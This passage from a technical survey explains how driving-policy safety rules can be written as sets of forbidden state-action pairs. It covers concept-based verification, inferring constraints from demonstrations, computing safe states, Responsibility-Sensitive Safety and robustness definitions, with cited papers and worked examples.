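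A second model can recognise the condition instead. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar rule, that if the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the network must never suggest steering strongly to the left. The network, which came from Audi, computes a car's next waypoint and orientation directly from camera images, as a standby for the main system.

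A person first labelled images by whether the road bends to the right. A small classifier then learned to predict these labels from the values of neurons in one of the network's last layers, instead of from the image. The rest of the network takes the same values as input, so a solver can check whether any values make the classifier output "bends right" while the network steers far left. If there are none, and the classifier is always correct, the network obeys the rule. The solver doesn't need to handle pixels or the many earlier layers.

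If the solver can choose any neuron values, it finds violations that no real image would cause. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron's values, and of the differences between neighbouring neurons, over images from a section of the German A9 motorway, and searched only within those limits. The proof holds only within the same limits, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever the values leave them.

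Under these conditions, they could prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. The classifier failed for other conditions. For example, it did little better than chance at recognising vehicles in adjacent lanes, probably because the late layers had already discarded information that the network did not need for its output. So a designer cannot count on being able to write a rule about traffic in the next lane this way, even if the camera shows that traffic clearly.

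If the classifier mistakes a bend for a clear straight road, the rule forbids turns that the car needs to make. If it misses a clear straight road, the proof leaves out an image that it should cover. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image has the property and the classifier misses it. They claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images. This probability can make the proof seem more complete than it is. Suppose that 20 per cent of images show a clear straight road and the classifier misses one in twenty of those. Then γ is 0.01 and the guarantee holds with probability 0.99, but the proof omits 5 per cent of the images the rule is about.

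Later work uses larger models as recognisers. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes rules in which one network stands for "there is a stop sign" and a solver checks whether the controller decides to slow down. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its concepts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and their descriptions. It maps the internal values of an image classifier to those of the vision-language model, so that a designer can write requirements using ordinary words for what an image shows.

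Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace pixel space with the smaller space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They train it on pictures from the driving simulator CARLA, in one case turning each picture into a point in eight dimensions. They label the points by steering action, enclose the points for one range of actions in a convex region, and check that the controller steers within that range for every image the autoencoder can generate from the region.

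Such regions have simple boundaries, which suits a solver, but their labels describe the steering rather than the road. In the formal construction, a region collects images for which the controller under test already gives the desired output, so the check can find inconsistencies between those examples but cannot show that the controller's outputs for them were correct. To test the rule against sharp turns, a designer would have to label the points "clear and straight" from another source. The result also depends on the controller responding to a reconstructed image almost as it does to the original; the target difference is about 1 per cent.

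The opposite approach keeps the rule in terms of κ, d and v and generates the image from them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera during verification with a learned model that turns each state into one image, and tests the method on four control tasks. This removes the need for a recogniser, but the proof holds for a real car only to the extent that the generated images resemble what its camera would record.

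In *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026) use fixed definitions to compute relations in traffic scenes and compare the results with manual annotations of 200 scenarios from each of two driving datasets. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.94 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, so definitions written in advance can come close to human judgement. However, the paper's reasoning results assume correct information about the scene, which a car with only a camera would first have to extract from its images.

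*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests vision-language models as monitors that flag unsafe trajectories in CARLA. The reported gains imply that, on unfamiliar scenarios, the unadjusted Qwen model caught about 5 per cent of unsafe cases and the unadjusted Cosmos model about 39 per cent. Adding a learned score and calibrating on labelled examples raised these figures to 89.6 and 88.4 per cent. A rule that relied on such a monitor would still miss about one unsafe case in ten. According to the paper, differences between the calibration scenarios and the new ones also affect performance, and reliable labels for violations such as failing to yield are hard to obtain.

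### Inferring the set from demonstrations

A designer who cannot write the formula may still have recordings of good drivers. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) shows how to infer a forbidden set from such recordings. It defines a constraint as a set of state-action pairs, as in B. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is known (for example, "reach the goal by a short route") and the forbidden pairs are unknown.

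They assume that people prefer journeys with high reward but do not choose perfectly. In a model without randomness in its transitions, the probability of a journey ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all possible journeys. A constraint removes the journeys that violate it, so Z shrinks and every remaining journey becomes more probable. If the removed journeys had a total probability of p, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. The best explanation of the recordings is therefore the constraint that removes as much probability as possible without removing any journey that somebody made.

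Taken literally, this principle forbids every pair that does not appear in the recordings, because each further ban can only raise the probability of what people did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by allowing only simple candidates. A candidate forbids one state, one action, or one feature, such as all the pairs that involve crossing a marked area. The algorithm adds candidates one at a time:

1. Start with an empty forbidden set.
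2. For each candidate, calculate the share of journeys expected to violate it under the known reward and the constraints found so far.
3. Discard every candidate that a recorded journey violates, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. If adding it would hardly bring the predicted journeys closer to the recorded ones, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

The fourth step measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A low stopping threshold lets in more false constraints, especially with fewer than ten recordings.

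Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated journeys from one bottom corner to the other. It correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and few journeys would have included that move even if it had been allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three cells outside it.

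The missing diagonal shows why a pair that experts never chose need not be forbidden. Suppose we would expect 60 per cent of journeys to use a short cut under the known reward, but none of 100 recorded journeys does. Banning the short cut makes each recorded journey 2.5 times as likely, and all 100 together more than 10³⁹ times as likely. If we would expect only one journey in a thousand to use it, the ban makes the 100 recordings only about 1.1 times as likely, because even without a ban there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of them used the short cut.

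The method is poorly suited to the rule against sharp turns. A driver who wants to arrive soon and comfortably has no reason to swerve on a clear straight road, so the lack of swerves in the recordings is only weak evidence that swerving is banned. The method works best when breaking the rule would have helped the driver. A ban on a single state or steering angle is also too crude, so the designer would have to supply "sharp turn on a clear straight road" as a feature, and defining that feature takes most of the work of writing the formula.

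Rezaee and Yadmellat adapted the idea to recorded traffic, which is messier than a grid. They used the US 101 highway recordings from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicles filmed from above. For each recorded situation, a planner chooses the best of 91 candidate trajectories under the current constraints. State-action pairs from the human driver's trajectory are labeled "allowed". Pairs from the planner's trajectory are labeled "forbidden" if a separate model classifies them as unlike anything in the recordings. A neural network learns to distinguish the two groups, the planner chooses again under the updated constraints, and the cycle repeats.

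With the finished constraints, the planner's trajectory led to a collision in 0.5 per cent of cases and left the road in 0.3 per cent. In another 1.6 per cent, the planner found no trajectory that satisfied the constraints, which Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute to the constraints being rather restrictive. The learned set forbids too much in some situations and too little in others. The test covered only one planned trajectory at a time, and the other vehicles moved exactly as they had in the recording, even if the car did something different.

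This method forbids only the unfamiliar state-action pairs that the planner would otherwise use, which is milder than forbidding every unobserved pair. But it still treats those pairs as wrong because they are unfamiliar. If the recordings contain no emergency swerves, the network may learn to forbid a swerve when one is needed.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) treat unvisited pairs as unlabelled at first. They train a policy on the known reward and keep the trajectories that earn clearly more than the expert's, assuming that these must have broken some rule. Within those trajectories, they mark a point as forbidden if its average distance to the nearest demonstrated points exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero forbids nearly everything the expert did not visit, while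 a large one forbids little. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold is tricky and that some such parameter is generally unavoidable, because infinitely many forbidden sets fit the same demonstrations. A designer inferring the driving rule this way would still have to choose how far a turn must be from the recorded steering to count as sharp.

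## Actions that are harmless now and unsafe later

Some actions do no damage themselves but lead to a state in which every further action ends in harm. A sharp turn on a clear straight road is different, because it is wrong as soon as the policy makes it. The toy car never reaches such a state, because it can always brake in front of an obstacle. A real car may be too close to the obstacle and moving too fast to stop, and at that point a rule that forbids only the crash can't prevent it.

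### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is d cells from a wall and moves v cells per step, where d runs from 0 to 6 and v from 0 to 3, giving 28 states. At each step the policy changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. An action that would take the speed outside its range leaves it unchanged. The car crashes if d falls below 0.

A designer who forbids only immediate crashes rules out every pair whose new speed is greater than d. Suppose the car starts at d = 6 with v = 2 and keeps its speed as long as the rule permits. It moves to d = 4, then 2, then 0. There, even braking moves the car one more cell, so all three actions crash. The mistake was keeping its speed at d = 2. Braking at that point would have taken the car to d = 1 with v = 1, and braking again would have stopped it.

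To catch this mistake, the designer needs to know the safe states, which are those from which some policy can avoid harm forever. The designer can find them by starting with all 28 states and repeatedly removing those with no action that leads to a remaining state. The first round removes the states (d, v) = (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), where even braking leads to a crash. The second round removes (2, 3), because braking there leads to (0, 2) and the other actions cause a crash. The third round removes nothing, so the remaining 24 states are safe.

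In a safe state, an action is allowed if it leads to another safe state:

| Distance d | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0 | −1 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 1 or 2 | all | −1, 0 | −1 | unsafe |
| 3 to 5 | all | all | −1, 0 | −1 |
| 6 | all | all | all | all |

The 24 safe states have 72 state-action pairs. Seven of these cause an immediate crash, and another 11 lead to an unsafe state without an immediate crash. A rule that forbids only immediate crashes would allow those 11.

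In this example, a formula gives the same answer. A car that brakes at every step from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, so a state is safe exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

Fully shading the rows for the four unsafe states would leave no good policy. The designer can instead leave these rows unshaded or allow only the least damaging action, such as braking. A policy that starts in a safe state and obeys the table never reaches an unsafe one.

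### The general procedure

The same method works for any finite model in which the designer can mark the harmful states:

1. Start with all states that are not themselves harmful.
2. Remove every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the remaining set.

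"Avoid harm forever" is a requirement on whole runs, but this procedure turns it into an equivalent set of allowed state-action pairs. A policy that avoids harm from every safe state never takes an action in those states that could lead to an unsafe state, because no policy can guarantee avoiding harm from an unsafe state. Conversely, a policy that takes only allowed actions never leaves the safe states.

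Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, describes two ways to state such a requirement. The designer can require the car to avoid unsafe states, such as driving so close to the vehicle ahead that a crash is inevitable if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Or the designer can require the car to stay inside a forward invariant set, which is a set of states where some control input can always keep the car in the set. The safe states that the procedure finds are the largest such set that contains no harmful state.

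The procedure needs a model of the environment that at least lists the possible outcomes of each action. Krasowski notes that a model of the car is often available, but that other road users are harder to model because nobody knows how they will move. A simple model that overestimates what they can do can be used instead. If it overestimates too much, only trivially safe actions remain, such as standing still at a junction.

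### Random outcomes

Suppose the brakes in the wall example fail one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged. A worst-case analysis includes the possibility that they fail at every step, however unlikely that is, so a moving car is never certain to stop. The procedure therefore removes every state with a speed above 0, and the only good policies left are those that keep the car standing still.

The designer can instead ask for a sufficiently high probability of avoiding harm. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, developed an early method of this kind. They compute, for each pair, the highest probability P(s, a) of meeting a requirement if the policy takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. For the requirement "no collision before reaching the goal", P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision,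 and elsewhere it satisfies

P(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states and the maximum over the actions in each of them. This is the equation for Q* without rewards or discounting. An action is acceptable if P(s, a) exceeds a threshold λ.

In the example with unreliable brakes, suppose the requirement is to stop before the wall and λ is 0.95. At d = 2 with v = 1, the probability of stopping in time, counting later attempts, is 0.999 if the agent brakes now and 0.99 if it keeps its speed for one more step, so both actions are acceptable. At d = 1 with v = 1, only braking is acceptable. At d = 0 with v = 1, the best action has a probability of 0.9, which is below λ, so no action is acceptable. In such states, Bouton and colleagues choose the action with the highest probability.

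The method was tested on a simulated left turn across a junction without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian, and with the threshold λ set to 0.9999. An agent that chose at random among the acceptable actions had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took 87 time steps on average. An agent trained to choose among them also had no collisions and took 28 steps. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty for collisions, took 22 steps but collided in 0.96 per cent of runs. The random agent's success suggests that the sets themselves prevented the collisions. But the test could not confirm that the threshold was met, since a policy with a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision.

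Bouton and colleagues claim that the trained policy meets the requirement with the chosen probability. Applying the threshold to each state-action pair does not ensure this, because P(s, a) assumes the best behaviour after the current action. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns the car to the same state, from which a safe route is available. Its value is 0.99, so it passes a threshold of 0.95 every time. A policy that takes it 50 times has only a 61 per cent chance of avoiding a crash. This cannot happen under a worst-case rule, because the actions it allows carry no risk.

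For a scenario with both another car and a pedestrian, one study solved two simpler problems, one with only the other car and one with only the pedestrian, and allowed the actions that were acceptable in both. When no action was acceptable in both, the controlled car braked hard, which the study says was always safe in its scenario. In general, though, an action that is safe in each problem separately can be unsafe when the two are combined. It may be safe with respect to the other car because the controlled car can still swerve left, and safe with respect to the pedestrian because it can still swerve right, even though no single manoeuvre avoids both. The designer therefore has to combine the harmful states from both problems before computing the safe states.

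### Faults in a trained policy

A crash often follows from a decision made several steps earlier, so repairing a policy means finding that decision. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a pair (s, π(s)) in which s is safe but the chosen action can lead to an unsafe state. A bug, by contrast, is any safe state from which following the policy may still lead to harm.

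In the run towards the wall, the states at d = 6, 4 and 2 are all bugs, since the policy crashes from each of them and another policy would not. The only fault is failing to slow down at d = 2. The final action before the crash is not a fault, because by then no action could have prevented the crash.

Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in harm contains at least one fault, because it must pass from a safe state to an unsafe one. Jain and colleagues look for faults in three stages. They first search for runs that end in harm, favouring random outcomes that bring the policy closer to harm. They then check whether another policy could have avoided the harm. Finally, they work backwards along the run to find the state-action pairs where it left the safe states.

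Their main algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches for a safe policy from a given state. It tries an action and follows all its outcomes. If any outcome proves unsafe, it goes back and tries another action. If an outcome leads back to a state on the path it is exploring, it treats that outcome as provisionally safe, because a policy that repeats a harmless loop forever stays safe. It uses Tarjan's algorithm, which finds groups of states that can all reach one another, to decide when a provisional result becomes final.

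The tests used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles, control tasks and transport problems. In one of these, a truck much like the car above changes its speed by one unit at a time and must not drive past either end of a line, but accelerating and braking can fail. TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the harmful runs, and almost always only one. Checking whether a single state was safe usually took a fraction of a second.

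Jain and colleagues also tested a restricted version that looks for a safe policy differing from the original in at most one or two decisions per run. Knowing that changing a single decision repairs a policy would be useful, but this version recognised far fewer bugs, because a safe alternative often goes round a loop, and a changed decision inside the loop counts again on every round.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, showed that TarjanSafe can be extremely slow by constructing a problem with d layers and only 2d + 2 states in which it has to follow all 2^d paths. They compared it with Prop-U, a fast form of the removal procedure that works backwards from the harmful states. Prop-U marks every pair that can lead to an unsafe state, and once all of a state's pairs are marked, it treats that state as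 unsafe too. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model. Step 4 of the procedure excludes exactly the marked pairs that start in safe states.

Listing the harmful states can be impossible for large models. The tests included problems with up to 80 variables, each bounded by 70, and Prop-U ran out of memory. Representing sets of states by compact diagrams did not help, because the diagrams grew too large after a few backward steps.

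A third algorithm, iPI, avoids both problems. It follows one action per state from the starting state. When it finds a state in which every action can lead to a known unsafe state, it marks that state as unsafe too and tries again. It stops when it has a policy that reaches no unsafe state, or when it has marked the starting state as unsafe. In the worst case, its running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the number of states, but it can finish much sooner if it finds a safe policy early.

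On the earlier test problems, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast. Schmalz and Jain then added a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to steer past obstacles forever, and iPI was exponentially faster at recognising its safe states. Both algorithms check one state at a time, which is enough for finding faults along a run. Building the complete allowed set requires checking every state, so in a large model a designer may have to compute U(s) only when the policy reaches s.

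### Repairing a policy outside the states it can handle

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use similar sets to repair a driving policy while changing as little of it as possible. They call a state feasible if the original policy, starting there, always avoids harm. They call a state recoverable if it is not feasible but other actions can bring the car back to a feasible state without harm. Both definitions assume deterministic transitions.

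If a policy keeps the car's speed constant until the car is two cells from the wall and then brakes at every step, every safe state with a speed of up to 2 is feasible, but no state with speed 3 is. At d = 3 with v = 3, for example, the car keeps its speed and reaches the wall too fast to stop. This state is recoverable, because braking once would take the car to d = 1 with v = 2, where the original policy can stop it in time. A safe state can be neither feasible nor recoverable if a different policy could avoid harm from there but could never bring the car back to a state the original policy can handle. Guan and Li found such states in a small two-dimensional example set on a motorway slip road.

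The edited policy has the form

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) δ(s),

where π is the unchanged original policy, δ is a learned correction and g is a gate, equal to 1 in recoverable states and 0 in feasible ones. Training rewards quick returns. A state from which the edited policy needs T steps to reach a feasible state has the value β^T, with β between 0 and 1, and a state from which it never returns safely has the value 0.

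With exact sets, the edited policy avoids harm as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. In the driving experiments, neural networks estimate the sets. Their training labels come from simulated runs of limited length, which cannot show that a policy stays safe forever. The gate opens when estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and closes when estimated feasibility rises above 0.9.

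The main test used 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The edited policy avoided this in 117 of the 244 and stayed safe in 1,451 of the other 1,464, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43 per cent, from 244 to 140. Retraining the whole network by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data repaired 45.5 per cent of the unsafe scenarios, compared with 48.0 per cent for the edited policy, but only 871 of the 1,464 safe ones stayed safe. This implies about 726 unsafe scenarios, three times as many as before.

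The gate opened in 83 per cent of the originally unsafe scenarios, so it must have opened in most of the 127 remaining failures. Some cars may have been beyond recovery, and in other cases the correction or the estimates may have been wrong, but the results do not distinguish between these causes.

One scenario also shows why a designer should not simply require the car to brake in danger. A car approached a red light while another vehicle entered its path from the side. Under the original policy, the car slowed down and the two collided. Under the edited policy, it sped up in three short intervals and passed safely, and removing either of the first two interventions caused a crash. Harm here means only a collision or leaving the road, so a designer who also cares about the red light has to add running it to the harmful outcomes.

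### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

When one car follows another, a formula can replace the search for safe states. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of definitions engineers can use to prove that a car will not cause an accident.

Let the rear car drive at speed v_r and the front car at v_f in the same direction. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, while the rear car accelerates at α for a response time ρ and only then brakes at b_r. The smallest safe distance is

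d_min = v_r ρ + ½ α ρ² + (v_r + α ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or 0 if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to set the parameters. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, α = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 25 + 1 + 91.1 = 117.1 m before stopping and the front car covers 39.1 m, so the safe distance is 78 m. If the rear car is a robot that responds in half a second, the safe distance is 58 m.

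A situation is "dangerous" when the distance is smaller than this. It may still be a safe state in the sense used above, because the rear car can escape it by acting correctly. The rear car must then follow the "proper response". During the response time after the danger begins, it may accelerate by at most α. After that it must brake by at least b_r until the distance is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving. The proper response is therefore a set of allowed actions in each dangerous state. In other states, the rule allows any action.

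A car that obeys this rule never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. Any collision must follow a dangerous period, which begins when the distance has only just stopped being safe. At that point the car starts the proper response, which is the rear-car behaviour used in the formula, so it stops in time.

The formula assumes that the front car does not brake harder than b_f or roll backwards. If it brakes at 10 m/s² in the example, it stops almost 8 m earlier, and a rear car that started 78 m behind and took the full stopping distance the formula allows would hit it. A higher b_f would cover this case but require larger gaps. As b_f grows without limit, the safe distance approaches 117 m, the gap needed if the car ahead were standing still. Traffic could not flow normally with gaps that large.

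Without assumptions about how other cars behave, no car on a busy road is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which cannot prevent the others from hitting it. A policy that avoided all such situations would have to keep the car parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, a weaker requirement than never being in one. They prove that no collisions occur if all cars give the proper response.

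The rules also apply when there are several other vehicles. Each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. If the definition also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could require the car to brake and accelerate at once. When sideways movement is included, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along and across the road, and the direction in which they became too close last determines the response. If another driver does not respond properly, the car must also try to avoid the collision, as long as this does not break its obligations to anyone else.

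### Adding memory to the state

The proper response depends on when the danger began. With the same speeds and the same gap, the rear car may still accelerate if the danger began only half a second ago, but must brake if it began longer ago. A set of state-action pairs can express this only if the state includes a timer. For sideways movement, the state must also record which of the two distances became unsafe last.

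A rule about histories can be rewritten as a rule about state-action pairs if each violation happens at a definite step and the state stores enough of the past to recognise that step. The designer adds a memory m to the state s, specifies how each action updates m, and forbids action a in the extended state (s, m) if a would complete a violation. For a ban on short sequences of pairs, m only has to store the last few pairs. A rule against turning left more often than right needs an unbounded counter, which makes the table of state-action pairs infinite. The policy must also take m as input, or it cannot choose different actions after different histories that end in the same s.

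Adding memory can also create new states from which failure is unavoidable, so the designer has to run the removal procedure on the extended model. Suppose the car near the wall may brake at most twice in a journey. The memory records whether it has 0, 1 or 2 braking steps left, which turns 28 states into 84. A car at speed 3 needs three braking steps to stop, so every state with speed 3 is now unsafe, however far away the wall is. The procedure removes every state in which the speed is greater than the number of braking steps left, and the rule then forbids accelerating to speed 3. Jain and colleagues similarly limit the number of changed decisions by pairing each state with the number of changes still available.

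"Eventually reach the destination" is a liveness property, so even with memory it can't be expressed as a ban on single state-action pairs. Suppose two junctions, s₁ and s₂, each have one road to the destination and one to the other junction. A policy can reach the destination by going from s₁ through s₂, or from s₂ through s₁. A set of allowed pairs that admits both policies must allow the road between the junctions in both directions, so it also admits a policy that drives back and forth forever.

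This also affects the method of Bouton and colleagues, even though their requirement mentions the goal. If waiting at a junction does not lower the chance of crossing safely later, waiting is acceptable at every step, so a policy that waits forever takes only acceptable actions. In their experiment, a reward for reaching the goal gave the trained agent an incentive to move.

To force progress through state-action pairs alone, a designer can allow only actions that bring the car closer to the destination by some fixed measure. In the example with two junctions, this rule would allow travel between them in at most one direction, and so exclude a policy that reaches the destination by going the other way. A deadline excludes fewer policies. Suppose the car is three cells from the wall and has to stop directly in front of it, at d = 0. This takes at least four steps: accelerate, keep the speed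 twice, and brake. If the state records the number of steps left, the removal procedure lets the car wait when at least five remain, but not when only four do.

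## Robustness to small changes in the state

A car's sensors never measure a state exactly, so a driving policy may receive slightly different readings each time it approaches the same obstacle. If it brakes when the sensor reads 45 m, it should also brake when the sensor reads 45.3 m. Researchers call a policy robust if such small changes do not alter its choice of action. A designer can write this requirement as a set of state-action pairs only after deciding which action is correct.

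### One allowed action in a neighbourhood

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier locally robust at an input if every input within a distance ε receives the same class. A policy that picks from a finite list of actions classifies states, so the definition carries over. Let s₀ be a reference state and a₀ the correct action there. Every state within ε of s₀ must then also receive a₀, and the forbidden set is

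B = {(s, a) : ‖s − s₀‖ ≤ ε and a ≠ a₀},

where ‖s − s₀‖ is the distance between the two states.

Suppose an obstacle is 45 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the designer wants the car to brake. The sensors may be wrong by up to 2 m and 0.5 m/s. The neighbourhood is then a box of states with distances from 43 to 47 m and speeds from 14.5 to 15.5 m/s. The designer adds a rule that forbids keeping straight and turning sharply inside this box and has no effect outside it.

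Sensor noise changes the policy's input but not the road. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model of such noise, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary replaces the true state s with a nearby state, the policy chooses an action for the replacement, and the environment then continues from s. When sensors are noisy, the states in B are therefore sensor readings, and the designer has to choose ε large enough for B to include the readings that s₀ can produce.

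### When safety and robustness are the same check

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The robot can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, it must not go forward for any reading within the noise range. They note that safety and robustness may coincide in a check like this, because both forbid certain actions in a neighbourhood of one state.

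The two checks are identical if the safety rule covers the same neighbourhood and leaves a₀ as the only allowed action. This is the case for a car that must brake before an obstacle. But the robot has two safe actions. If it turns left for some readings and right for others, it passes the safety check but is not locally robust. If it keeps switching between left and right, it may never get round the obstacle.

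A robust policy can still choose wrong actions. Izza and Marques-Silva's definition compares the classes of nearby inputs with the class the classifier gives the reference input, which may be incorrect. By that standard, a policy that always keeps straight is locally robust at every state and for every ε, even though it drives into obstacles. To exclude this policy, the designer has to supply a₀ independently of the policy under test.

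Serrano and Warren use "robustness" differently, to mean the share of solver queries that prove a region free of forbidden choices. This measure does not use a reference state or compare neighbouring states, so a policy can score perfectly even if the slightest change in its input makes it switch between two permitted actions. A policy that consistently makes the same forbidden choice scores zero.

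### Requiring the same action in all nearby states

A designer who does not know the correct actions might require only that nearby states always receive the same action:

if ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ε, then π(s) = π(s′), for all states s and s′.

Izza and Marques-Silva call this global robustness. No set of allowed pairs can express it, for the same reason that no such set can require a car to use the same side on two stretches of road. The policies "always brake" and "always keep straight" both satisfy the requirement, but a mixture of them that keeps straight at 50 m and brakes at 49.9 m does not.

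The requirement is also far too strict if the policy has discrete actions and the states form a connected space. Suppose ε is 0.5 m and the policy keeps straight when an obstacle is 100 m away. It must then keep straight at 99.5 m, therefore at 99 m, and, after 190 such steps, at 5 m. However small ε is, steps of at most ε connect any two states in such a space, so the policy must take the same action everywhere.

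The chain breaks if the state space has gaps wider than ε. If a state variable is 1 when a detector reports an obstacle and 0 otherwise, no small step leads from one value to the other, and the policy can keep straight at 0 and brake at 1. But this only moves the problem into the detector, whose output has to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere as its input changes.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove the corresponding result for classifiers with real-valued inputs. Every such classifier with more than one class fails near some input. This rules out a guarantee for all inputs but not one for a chosen input, so their conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile is too broad. In their example, a classifier of single numbers changes class at about 0.695. It is locally robust at 0.4 for any ε up to about 0.29, but at 0.7 only up to about 0.005. They are right, however, that a sample can mislead.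 With ε = 0.005, all five training points pass, so a tester who checked only those would miss the inputs near 0.695 that fail.

### Weaker definitions

The simplest way to avoid the chain is to require robustness only around selected reference states. If the designer specifies a correct action for each reference state, the requirement is still a set of state-action pairs. Neighbourhoods with different correct actions must not overlap. For example, if the car should brake at 45 m and keep straight at 65 m, an ε of 10 m would require both actions at 55 m, so no policy would be good. States between the neighbourhoods remain unchecked. Izza and Marques-Silva object that nobody would need machine learning if the inputs were known in advance, but a designer may still value a guarantee for a few critical situations.

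For continuous actions such as steering, the designer can allow the action to change a little:

if ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ε, then |π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ δ.

Over a chain of n steps, the action can then change by up to nδ, so the car can steer differently in distant states. This condition still compares the actions chosen in two states. The designer can turn it into a set of state-action pairs by fixing a reference action and forbidding, throughout the neighbourhood, every action that differs from it by more than δ.

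A related condition limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the action and the change in the state that causes it. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) connects this constant to how much performance a policy can lose when a bounded adversary disturbs its input. The paper limits the constant over the whole state space because computing a separate limit at every state is intractable. This global limit is cautious because a policy that changes quickly in one small region has a large constant, even if it changes slowly everywhere else.

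A third option exempts states near a decision boundary, where the policy switches from one action to another. *Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a classifier that abstains on inputs within a fixed distance of a boundary. Computing this distance exactly is generally infeasible for neural networks, so the classifier searches for a small change that would alter its answer and uses the result to decide whether to abstain. A moving car cannot abstain, so a driving policy would need a fallback that is acceptable on both sides of the boundary, such as slowing down gently.

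Li and colleagues build the exemption into the definition instead. They count only nearby states with the same optimal actions as the true state, and call these the intrinsic neighbourhood. If an adversary can move the input only within this neighbourhood, an optimal policy is also optimal under attack. This follows almost directly from the restriction, because the adversary cannot present a state with different optimal actions.

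The result is therefore useful only if the restriction excludes few states. Li and colleagues prove that the affected states all lie within ε of a tie between optimal actions, or of a jump in Q* that changes the optimal action. They estimate that the volume of these states shrinks roughly as ε^d, where d is the number of state variables. This estimate seems too optimistic when Q* is continuous. If braking is the only optimal action in one state and keeping straight is the only one in another, every path between them crosses a tie. The ties then form a boundary, and the volume of the band around it shrinks only in proportion to ε. With one tie on a 100 m stretch and ε = 1 m, the band covers 2 per cent. Adding variables that do not affect the tie leaves this share unchanged.

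Errors near a tie between two actions usually lower the return only slightly, because the actions have almost the same value, but errors near a jump in value can lower it much more. For example, a car that can only just stop before an obstacle may crash if a slightly wrong reading delays its braking.

### Errors that add up

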